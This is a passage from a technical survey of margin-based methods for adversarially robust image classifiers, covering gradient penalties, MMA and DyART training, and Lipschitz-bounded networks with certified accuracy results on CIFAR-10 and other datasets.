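A third option is to penalise the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Sokolić and colleagues penalised a simplified version of its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the outputs are the logits, the rows of the Jacobian are the gradients $g_k$, and its squared Frobenius norm is the sum in the EMR objective. EMR therefore differs from a plain Jacobian penalty mainly in using a form that takes less computation.

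### The part of the gradients that all classes share

Both forms of EMR penalise the gradients themselves, although the effective margin depends only on differences between gradients. Liu and Chan do not discuss this weakness. Hein and Andriushchenko had already pointed out that small individual gradients are sufficient but not necessary for small differences.

Suppose that the gradients of two classes at some input are $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Subtracting their mean, $(2,0)$, from both gives $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The difference is $(2,0)$ in both cases, so the effective margin is the same for any given logit margin. The penalties are very different:

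| Gradients | Difference | Exact penalty | Cheap penalty, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | 10 | 4 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | 2 | 0 |

Subtracting the mean of the last layer's weight vectors from each of them, and the mean bias from each bias, changes all the logits at an input by the same amount. This doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made the general point that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss or its gradient. A penalty on the loss gradient is therefore unaffected. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a numerical check in which shifts of the last layer, combined with changes of basis, altered no probability by more than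 about $3\times10^{-14}$.

For $K$ classes with mean gradient $\bar g$, the exact penalty splits into two parts:

$$\sum_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2=K\,\lVert\bar g\rVert^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j<k}\lVert g_j-g_k\rVert^2$$

In the example this is $8+2$. The first part has no effect on any margin, and recentring the last layer removes it. The second part contains the squared denominators of the effective margin for every pair of classes, so the exact form still penalises the right quantity, although most pairs do not involve the true class.

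The waste is probably small in practice. The derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits sum to zero, as *The Z-loss* (2016) notes, so cross-entropy never changes the mean of the last layer's weight vectors, while weight decay shrinks it at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight-decay coefficient of $5\times10^{-4}$ and the common momentum of 0.9, the mean would fall below a hundredth of its initial size within about 25 epochs of Liu and Chan's CIFAR-10 training, even without EMR.

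The form that takes less computation has a more serious problem. With equal weights, it penalises only $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, and the mean gradient $\bar g$ does not affect the differences between logits. After recentring, the penalty is zero for gradients of $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and also for gradients of $(100,0)$ and $(-100,0)$, which put the boundary a hundred times closer for the same logits.

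Liu and Chan used $t=40$ when they added EMR to plain adversarial training. At that temperature, the weights are close to equal unless the logits differ by tens. If one of ten logits is 10 higher than the other nine, its class gets a weight of 12.5% and each of the others gets 9.7%. At $t=1$, the same class would get more than 99.9%. In the two-class example with logits of 2 and −2, recentring lowers the penalty at $t=40$ from 4.2 to 0.0025.

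What remains after recentring is small but not meaningless. Let $V(x)$ be the variance of the $K$ logits at $x$. For a large $t$,

$$\sum_k p_k\,g_k\approx\bar g+\frac{1}{2t}\nabla_x V(x)$$

Once $\bar g$ has vanished, the form that needs less computation penalises how quickly the spread of the logits, $V$, changes with the input. Doubling all the logits multiplies this penalty by 16, so it could limit their scale. But at $t=40$ the penalty equals the squared norm of $\nabla_x V$ divided by 6,400, and Liu and Chan do not report how large that gradient is in their networks.

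It is therefore unclear why Liu and Chan measured a gain of roughly two points under AutoAttack with these settings. In their parameter search on a ResNet-18, a higher temperature generally improved accuracy under ten-step PGD, although it weakens the only part of the penalty that recentring cannot remove. One possible cause is that the penalty on $\bar g$ flattens the earlier layers as a side effect early in training, while the mean weight vector is still large. A difference in weight decay is a less likely cause. The coefficient was $5\times10^{-4}$ with EMR and $1\times10^{-3}$ without it, but they had searched from $2\times10^{-4}$ to $1\times10^{-3}$ for the baseline.

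The objection is weaker for the other large experiments, in which Liu and Chan combined EMR with TRADES and several other methods at $t=0.1$ or $t=1$. At these values, most of the weight usually falls on the predicted class. If the two classes in the example are equally common and each class's logit has the same gradient at every input, the average penalty is 5 before recentring and 1 after it, and no other shift of the last layer makes it smaller. Training can then reduce the penalty further only by bringing the gradients of the two classes closer together, which does increase the effective margin if the logits stay the same.

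For $t=40$, one could distinguish between the explanations by repeating the training with and without EMR, recentring the last layer after every step in both runs. The mean gradient would then be zero throughout, so any remaining gain would have to come from the variance term.

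## Training on the measured distance to the boundary

The effective margin uses the gradient at the training example itself, so it can be inaccurate if the gradient changes between the example and the boundary. A search can instead find an actual boundary point near the example and measure the distance to it, as attacks such as DeepFool and FAB do for trained networks. Training on this distance by gradient descent also requires its derivative with respect to the parameters, but the search returns only a point.

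### How the distance depends on the parameters

Let $m(x,\theta)$ be the logit margin at $x$, let $\hat x$ be the nearest boundary point, and let $d=\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_2$ be its distance from $x$. The logit margin is zero at $\hat x$. If a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters moves the nearest boundary point by $\Delta\hat x$, the logit margin must still be zero there:

$$\nabla_x m(\hat x,\theta)^\top\Delta\hat x+\nabla_\theta m(\hat x,\theta)^\top\Delta\theta=0$$

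The line from $x$ to $\hat x$ also meets the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise some other boundary point would be closer. The line therefore points exactly against $\nabla_x m$, and the distance changes by

$$\Delta d=\frac{(\hat x-x)^\top\Delta\hat x}{d}=-\frac{\nabla_x m(\hat x,\theta)^\top\Delta\hat x}{\lVert\nabla_x m(\hat x,\theta)\rVert_2}$$

Combining the two equations eliminates the unknown $\Delta\hat x$:

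$$\nabla_\theta d=\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_x m(\hat x,\theta)\rVert_2}$$

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proved that the two gradients are proportional. Its loss is the negative logit margin, so lowering it at the nearest boundary point moves the boundary away from the example. The printed formula lacks the minus sign, but the algorithm steps in the right direction. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) derived the form above and extended it to other norms. For L-infinity distances, the denominator becomes the L1 norm.

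In the linear example, the gradient of $w^\top\hat x$ with respect to $w$ is the boundary point $\hat x=(0.24,-0.18)$. Dividing it by $\lVert w\rVert=5$ gives $(0.048,-0.036)$, the same full derivative as before. Elsayed and colleagues take a shortcut by holding the denominator constant, which is equivalent to evaluating the formula at $x$ instead of $\hat x$.

The shortcut brings back part of the scale problem. In a homogeneous network, enlarging all the parameters by 1% changes the logit margin at any point in proportion to the margin's current value. The margin is zero at $\hat x$, so the correct gradient has no component that merely enlarges the logits. But the margin is positive at a correctly classified $x$, so the shortcut's gradient has such a component.

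Deep Defense, an earlier method by Yan and colleagues, instead differentiates through the search for the boundary. It runs DeepFool, which replaces the network with a linear approximation, steps to the boundary of that approximation and repeats. For a two-class score $f$, one step is $-f\,\nabla f/\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2^2$. DeepFool takes one to three steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and three to six on ImageNet. The length of the summed steps estimates the distance to the boundary, and differentiating this estimate through all the steps requires second derivatives. The penalty moves the boundary away from correctly classified examples and towards misclassified ones, which may then end up on the correct side.

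Their adversarial margin maximisation networks use the same kind of L2 estimate, but mainly to improve clean accuracy. For a linear classifier with balanced classes, summing the distances directly would again give the nearest-centroid boundary. The penalty therefore applies a function to each distance to change how much near and distant examples count.

### MMA: a perturbation size for each example

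MMA (max-margin adversarial) training, the method of Ding and colleagues, applies a hinge loss to the measured distance of each correctly classified example and ordinary cross-entropy to the others:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\big(0,\,d_{\max}-d(x_i)\big)+\beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\mathrm{CE}(x_j,y_j)$$

To find a boundary point, the algorithm first runs PGD within a bound equal to the distance last stored for this example. It keeps only the direction of the resulting perturbation and searches along it for the point where the prediction changes, halving the interval at each step. It searches back towards $x$ if PGD changed the prediction, and farther out if not. It then stores the new distance for the next pass through the data. Each image is thus perturbed in training by its own measured distance to the boundary, which may be 2/255 for one image and 15/255 for another. Because PGD looks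 for a high loss rather than a short path, the boundary point found this way may not be the nearest one.

In practice, MMA replaces the largest wrong logit with a smooth maximum, $\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}$. Where this equals the true class's logit, the true class has probability one half. The gradient of cross-entropy there is half the gradient of the smoothed loss, so Ding and colleagues can train with cross-entropy at the boundary points. However, they leave out the division by $\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert$. For a single example this changes only the length of the step, but in a batch it changes the balance between examples. If one example's logit margin falls five times as steeply at the boundary as another's, it gets five times too much influence relative to the other.

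They also add cross-entropy on the clean images, with a weight of one third. Without this term, the loss became so flat around the images that it was hard to find good boundary points with PGD.

Their analysis shows why a single bound $\epsilon$ for all examples can be a poor choice. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than an example's distance to the boundary, adversarial training on the logit margin raises a lower bound on that distance. If $\epsilon$ is larger, a training step that lowers the adversarial loss can bring the boundary closer. Suppose the logit margin at distance $t$ from the example is $1-2t$, so that the boundary is at $t=0.5$ and the logit margin at $\epsilon=1$ is −1. An update that changes the logit margin to $0.4-t$ raises its value at $\epsilon$ to −0.6, which lowers the adversarial loss, but it also moves the boundary to $t=0.4$.

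Ding and colleagues tracked the L2 distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images from the decision boundary. At the end of adversarial training with a bound of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were less than 0.05 away, compared with 20.4% after MMA. Adversarial training at an L-infinity bound of 24/255 reached only 10.9% clean accuracy, which is close to chance. When they raised the bound from zero over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy reached 58.4%, which fits the analysis.

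In the main comparison, an image counts as robust if it withstands 320 PGD attacks, ten on the tested network and the rest transferred from other networks. MMA with $d_{\max}=32/255$ had 84.4% clean accuracy, 47.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 had 85.1%, 46.5% and 12.3%, so MMA's advantage was mostly at the larger bound. TRADES did better than both at 8/255, with 52.9%.

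MMA compared less favourably with adversarial training when Xu and colleagues later tested both with AutoAttack. On a wide residual network at 8/255, MMA reached 44.0% accuracy and adversarial training 53.2%. The training set-ups differ, so the weaker attacks in the first comparison are only one possible reason for the change.

### Conflicting movements of the boundary

Each update to the parameters moves the boundary relative to every example at once. For each example, the rate at which the distance grows is the product of $\nabla_\theta d$ and the direction of the update. Xu and colleagues call this rate the speed of the boundary. A negative speed means the boundary is approaching the example.

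Xu and colleagues measured the speeds during single steps of adversarial training on a ResNet-18, starting from two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% accuracy under PGD. Among correctly classified images less than 8/255 from the boundary, 28.8% and 29.4% had a negative speed, meaning the boundary was moving towards them, even though the network was training on those images. The researchers call this conflicting dynamics.

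A step that increases one example's distance to the boundary can reduce another's. If the distances of two examples have the parameter gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$, a step along their sum, $(-1,1)$, increases the second distance at a rate of 3 and reduces the first at a rate of 1. Weighting the first example by 3 changes the step to $(1,1)$, which increases the first distance and reduces the second. With a weight of 2.25, both distances increase. Weighting the examples can therefore make both distances grow in some cases, but in others it only determines which one shrinks.

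### DyART

DyART (dynamics-aware robust training) gives more weight to examples near the boundary. It adds to cross-entropy on clean images a cost $h(d)$ for each correctly classified one, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$:

$$h(d)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha d}, & d<r_0\\ 0, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The gradient of this cost is $-e^{-\alpha d}\,\nabla_\theta d$, so an example's weight falls exponentially with its distance and drops to zero at $r_0$. Because $h$ applies only to correctly classified images, training begins with a burn-in of ten epochs on cross-entropy alone.

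With the CIFAR-10 settings, $\alpha=3$ and $r_0=16/255$, the exponential hardly matters, because an image at the boundary gets only 1.2 times the weight of an image 16/255 away. Most of the prioritising comes from the cut-off at $r_0$. The ablations by Xu and colleagues support this. With $\alpha=0$, which weights all images within $r_0$ equally, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.8%, compared with 54.7% for $\alpha=3$.

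Finding the boundary point takes most of the computation. FAB linearises the boundary between the true class and every other class, moves to the nearest of these linear boundaries with a bias towards the original image, and repeats. Each iteration takes one backward pass per class. DyART avoids this by searching for a soft boundary, where the true class's logit equals a smooth maximum of the others:

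$$z_y(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\beta z_j(x)}=0$$

The smooth maximum is never below the true maximum, so the soft boundary is never farther from the image than the real boundary. With ten classes and $\beta=5$, the real logit margin on the soft boundary is at most $(\log 9)/5\approx0.44$, and it is almost zero if one wrong class dominates. Each true class has only one soft boundary, so an iteration takes a single backward pass.

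The scale problem returns here in a limited form. Doubling all the logits has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, which moves the soft boundary closer to the real boundary and increases the measured distance. But the measured distance cannot exceed the distance to the real boundary, so enlarging logits that are already large increases it only slightly.

DyART runs 20 iterations of the adapted search and then checks two conditions. The soft logit margin must be close to zero, and the pixels that have moved the full distance must have moved in the right direction. About 95% of the points pass, and training discards the rest. A nearest point in the L-infinity norm must also meet a third condition, that every pixel that can still affect the logit margin has moved the full distance. Xu and colleagues do not enforce this condition because doing so would take too many iterations. DyART therefore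 applies a gradient formula that is exact at a nearest point to points that are only approximately nearest.

### What DyART achieved

Xu and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks, wide residual networks with 28 layers, on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack. All the DyART networks in the table used $\lambda=1000$:

| Training | Clean | Bound 8/255 | Bound 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
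| TRADES | 82.9% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| DyART, $\alpha=3$, $r_0=16/255$ | 85.6% | 54.7% | 20.8% |
| DyART, $\alpha=0$, $r_0=16/255$ | 85.1% | 54.8% | 21.6% |
| DyART, $\alpha=0$, $r_0=20/255$ | 82.2% | 54.8% | 24.8% |

At the usual bound, DyART has 1.5 points higher robust accuracy than adversarial training at the same clean accuracy, and less than half a point higher than TRADES, which has lower clean accuracy. The cut-off $r_0$ has a larger effect. Raising it by 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by about three points and raises robust accuracy by about three points at 16/255, but doesn't change it at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, DyART reached 18.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 and adversarial training reached 16.5%.

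Conflicting movements were rarer with DyART than with adversarial training, but they still occurred. In the non-robust network, 29.2% of images less than 4/255 from the boundary had a negative speed in a step of adversarial training, compared with 15.3% in a step of DyART.

Another DyART network reached 63.9% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy after training on ten million additional images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Xu and colleagues did not train the other methods on these images, so the gain of about nine points shows the value of the data rather than the method.

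DyART also takes more computation than adversarial training. On a ResNet-18, one batch took 0.53 seconds with adversarial training, 1.17 seconds with DyART using 20 search steps, and 0.74 seconds with DyART using 10.

### Reweighting without measuring the distance

MAIL, a method from 2021, also concentrates on vulnerable examples. It keeps the loss of adversarial training or TRADES but gives more weight to examples with a small probability margin, which is the probability of the true class minus the largest probability among the other classes. The network already computes these probabilities, so MAIL does not need to search for the boundary.

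The probability margin depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes it equals $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the logit margin. In the linear example, doubling the weights raises it from 0.905 to 0.995 without moving the boundary. MAIL may therefore treat an image as safe because its logits are large. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, MAIL combined with TRADES had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than TRADES alone. GAIRAT, which weights an image by the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction, reached only 38.2% at 8/255.

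Giving more weight to vulnerable examples may not be desirable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. When the learning rate fell at epoch 100 of adversarial training, the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images under attack, and robust accuracy on test images dropped rapidly. Removing hard images from training at that point improved robust accuracy.

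Lee and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. To counter it, they keep the hard images but soften each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. They did not rank the images by distance, so the experiment does not test DyART directly. DyART and MMA may avoid part of the problem, because neither trains the network to move the boundary away from an image it misclassifies.

### Adding DyART's parts one at a time

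DyART differs from Elsayed and colleagues' loss in several ways, and its results alone do not show which differences matter. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) added DyART's components to the older loss step by step. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their version of the older loss measures the linearised L-infinity distance only at the input and only to the wrong class with the highest logit.

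They tested each network at 8/255 with APGD on cross-entropy (APGD-CE), the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, and with the full AutoAttack. For each method, the table gives the network from their hyperparameter search that did best under APGD-CE:

| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised hinge loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
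| With burn-in and exponential loss, $\lambda=25$ | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, $\lambda=1000$ | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Hinge loss with FAB distance | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| Hinge loss with FAB distance and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The linearised loss with $\lambda=1000$ is a clear case of gradient masking, although Brooks and colleagues do not use the term. The network still classified almost half the test images correctly under APGD-CE, but at least one of the other three attacks caused it to misclassify nearly all of these. The boundary was therefore within 8/255 of nearly every image that the network classified correctly. For DyART, the other three attacks lowered accuracy by only a further 0.28 points.

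Large logits are a likely cause. The linearised loss uses the gradient at $x$, which has a component that enlarges the logits. Raising $\lambda$ from 25 to 1000 makes this component 40 times as strong relative to cross-entropy. AutoAttack's second attack uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, so it would not stall in the same way. Dividing the logits by a constant and attacking again, as Croce and Hein did for another model, would test this explanation. If accuracy stayed near 49%, something else would have to be distorting the gradients.

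Brooks and colleagues conclude that a burn-in helps, that a heavier penalty on small margins helps, that a more accurate distance does not necessarily help, and that an accurate gradient of the distance helps greatly. The first three conclusions rest on APGD-CE scores of networks that have almost no robustness under AutoAttack. The rise from 14.29% to 27.64% with a burn-in may mean only that APGD-CE failed more often. Similarly, the lower score with FAB's distance could come from less gradient masking, so it is not evidence that the boundary moved closer.

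Another problem with the evidence for the exponential loss is that Brooks and colleagues did not test the hinge loss at $\lambda=1000$, the setting at which the exponential loss reached 49.26%. The two losses should behave alike at the same $\lambda$, because with DyART's settings the exponential loss gives correctly classified images within the cut-off weights between 0.83 and 1, and the hinge loss gives every image within its threshold a weight of 1. At $\lambda=25$ their scores were close, at 26.78% and 27.64%. The search for the hinge loss stopped at 25, which was both the highest value tested and the best.

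The near-constant weights also suggest why a better distance estimate might achieve little. Under either loss, the distance determines whether an image is within the threshold but barely affects its weight. The gradient $\nabla_\theta d$ controls how the boundary moves, so if the gradient is inaccurate, the boundary moves the wrong way even when the distance is accurate.

This supports the suspicion of Brooks and colleagues that DyART owes its 33.24% to the closed-form gradient, but their experiments do not isolate the gradient's effect. Compared with the hinge loss that uses FAB and the soft boundary, DyART also has a burn-in, the exponential loss, a $\lambda$ 40 times as large and no margin term for misclassified images. They did not test DyART with the shortcut gradient and all its other parts unchanged. It is unclear how the two FAB variants obtained a gradient, because once the search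 has ended, the distance to the point it found no longer depends on the parameters.

The closed-form gradient is not sufficient by itself either. Brooks and colleagues also report the DyART network with the best clean accuracy from their search, which varied only the learning rate and batch size. Its accuracy was 84.89% on clean data, 18.77% under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack. They selected the networks in the table by APGD-CE score, which favours networks that mask gradients, so the search may have passed over more robust settings of the other methods.

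They did not include adversarial training or repeat runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear whether DyART itself causes the 16-point loss in clean accuracy or whether any robust VGG-16 would lose as much. On the much larger WRN-28-10, DyART and adversarial training had the same clean accuracy.

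## Logit margins with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The effective margin and DyART's search can both overestimate the input-space margin if the boundary comes closer elsewhere. A Lipschitz constant rules out this error because it limits how fast the logits can change anywhere in the input space. Dividing the logit margin by this limit gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change. This guarantee, known as a certificate, holds against every attack within that distance, so gradient masking cannot inflate it.

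### From a logit margin to a certified radius

Let $z(x)$ be the vector of logits, and let $L$ be a constant such that, for every input and every perturbation,

$$\lVert z(x+\delta)-z(x)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

If a perturbation changes the logits by a vector $\Delta$, the true class's lead over a wrong class $j$ changes by $\Delta_y-\Delta_j$. This is the inner product of $\Delta$ with a vector that has a 1 for class $y$, a −1 for class $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le\sqrt2\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The lead was at least the logit margin $m$, so no perturbation shorter than the certified radius $r$ can change the prediction:

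$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this bound in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and based a training method on it. Certified accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with $r\ge\epsilon$.

For the linear classifier with weight vectors $(2,1)$ and $(-1,-3)$, the smallest valid $L$ is the weight matrix's spectral norm, 3.62, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The input $(0.6,0.3)$ has a logit margin of 3, so its certified radius is $3/(1.414\times3.62)\approx0.59$, just below the true distance to the decision boundary, 0.6. Doubling the weights doubles both $m$ and $L$, so the radius doesn't change.

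Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats the last layer separately. If $L_h$ is a Lipschitz constant of the layers before it, the certified radius is the minimum of $(z_y-z_j)/(L_h\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2)$ over the wrong classes $j$. The linear classifier has no earlier layers, so $L_h=1$ and the formula gives exactly 0.6. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee uses the steepest slope near each input, which can give a larger radius but is hard to compute. A global constant needs computing only once per network, and each certificate then takes one forward pass.

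### Lipschitz-margin training

A certificate is of little use if the logit margin is small relative to $L$. In Lipschitz-margin training, the developer chooses a distance $c$, and the algorithm adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every wrong logit before computing cross-entropy. Softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, so this has the same effect as subtracting $\sqrt2\,cL$ from the true class's logit. The loss is therefore an additive-margin softmax whose margin depends on the network's own Lipschitz constant. With two classes it equals

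$$\log\big(1+e^{-\sqrt2\,L\,(r-c)}\big)$$

Both $r$ and $c$ are distances between inputs. The required margin grows with the logits, so this loss does not need AM-Softmax's normalised features and weights.

The loss has the same form as the adversarial training loss of a linear classifier, with $c$ in place of the attack bound. Scaling up the logits therefore lowers the loss only on examples whose certified radius exceeds $c$.

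The two methods differ in a deep network because adversarial training reduces the network's sensitivity near the training images, where its attacks search, while Lipschitz-margin training penalises a bound on the slope everywhere, including regions that contain no images. Because Lipschitz-margin training differentiates this bound with respect to the parameters, it can lower the loss by flattening the network as well as by raising the logit margin. If $c$ is extremely large, a network with constant logits becomes the best solution.

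### Bounding L layer by layer

Computing a deep network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so Tsuzuku and colleagues bound it by combining bounds for the network's parts. They multiply the bounds for successive layers and add the bounds for outputs that are summed, so a residual block $x+g(x)$ has a constant of at most $1+L_g$. Biases have no effect, and a ReLU has a constant of 1.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is again its spectral norm. Power iteration estimates it by repeatedly applying the layer and its transpose to a random vector, which turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most. During training, one iteration per step is enough because the weights change slowly, and this adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch. Batch normalisation multiplies each feature by a fixed factor at test time, so its constant is the largest of these factors.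 Earlier methods that limited the spectral norms of the weights left out batch normalisation, which could undo their effect.

The product of the layer constants can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100 and the certified radius is a hundred times too small. The product is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

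Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this looseness in a small convolutional network for 28-by-28-pixel images, the size of MNIST digits. After ordinary training, the layer-by-layer bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they found. The true factor may be smaller, because their search could have missed steeper slopes. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that DeepFool needed was 0.97. After Lipschitz-margin training, the factor fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation DeepFool needed against the ordinarily trained network.

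They also trained a 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and attacked it with the Carlini–Wagner method:

| Training | Clean | L2 bound 0.2 | L2 bound 0.5 | L2 bound 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

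Penalising the spectral norms alone did no better than weight decay. The gains from Lipschitz-margin training are large, but they were measured with an attack that used 100 iterations and no restarts. The certified radii on this network were small, with a median of about 0.029. Replacing some of the convolutions with average pooling and training with $c=0.1$ raised the median above 0.08 but lowered clean accuracy to 86%.

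Numerical bounds on $L$ remain vacuous for standard pre-trained networks, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*.

### Networks built to have L = 1

Later work avoids the loose product by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, usually with orthogonal weight matrices. An orthogonal matrix satisfies $W^\top W=I$, so it preserves the length of every vector. Because it stretches all directions equally, the mismatch between the two layers above cannot arise.

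*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to make a layer's weight matrix $W$ orthogonal. A penalty on $\lVert W^\top W-I\rVert^2$ pulls $W$ towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Parameterisation calculates $W$ from unconstrained numbers using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Manifold optimisation starts from an orthogonal matrix and changes the update rule so that each step leads to another orthogonal matrix.

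BRONet, a network by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, uses the parameterisation

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

For example, if $V$ is the single column $(1,1)^\top$, $W$ swaps the two coordinates and reverses their signs. $W$ stays orthogonal however gradient descent changes $V$.

The activation function matters too. A ReLU turns $(3,-2)$ into $(3,0)$, which shortens the vector. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts the features in pairs and preserves the vector's length. Ordinary attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so this approach does not apply directly to transformers.

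Brau and colleagues compare a standard ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's logit margin is 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a logit margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. Even with $L=1$, the certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, because the logit margin may shrink more slowly than the constant allows.

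### Margin and temperature

Fixing $L$ does not by itself make the logit margins large. A common loss for 1-Lipschitz networks subtracts an offset $\xi$ from the true class's logit and divides all logits by a temperature $t$ before the softmax. With two classes it is, up to a constant factor,

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(m-\xi)/t}\big)$$

Setting $\xi=\sqrt2\,\epsilon$ makes $\epsilon$ the target certified radius, as in Lipschitz-margin training. For a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, the offset $\xi$ is only 0.2.

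The temperature acts as the inverse of the scale $s$ in AM-Softmax, so a low value gives the examples nearest to the boundary the most influence. Like strong weight decay in a linear classifier, a high temperature favours a large average distance to the boundary and tolerates errors on difficult examples. Consistent with this, Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

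Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that changing the temperature after training leaves every certified radius the same, because dividing a trained network's logits by $t$ divides both $m$ and $L$ by $t$. During training, a lower temperature is equivalent to allowing a larger $L$, and the network learns a different function. Their method adjusts $L$ after each epoch until the network is calibrated, so that its confidence matches how often it is right. This selects a balance between accuracy and robustness without manual tuning, and developers can then use the offset to choose a different one.

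A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge every margin at once. Lai and colleagues support this with a bound showing that a small $L$ limits how well a network can fit a large dataset with wide margins. Their logit annealing loss multiplies cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^\beta$, where $p_y$ is the true class's probability after applying the offset and temperature. This factor shrinks as the margin grows, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other examples. On CIFAR-100, the loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

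### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines manifold optimisation with a design that replaces convolutions with shifts of features between neighbouring positions. The table compares its networks with BRONet and AOL, a 2022 network with almost orthogonal layers. The radii are L2 distances of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The networks in the last two rows were also trained on images from a diffusion model.

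| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
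| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. Enlarging LipNeXt without more data raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowers certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute this decline to robust overfitting, and generated images counteract it.

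With these images, the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has become small. It remains large on ImageNet, where a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, and a version trained for a radius of 1 reaches 41.0% and 22.4%.

All these percentages depend on $L$ being a true upper bound. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Rounding errors can also invalidate the bound. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo, a successor to Lipschitz-margin training. GloRo's reference program certified one model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

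### L2 radii and L-infinity bounds

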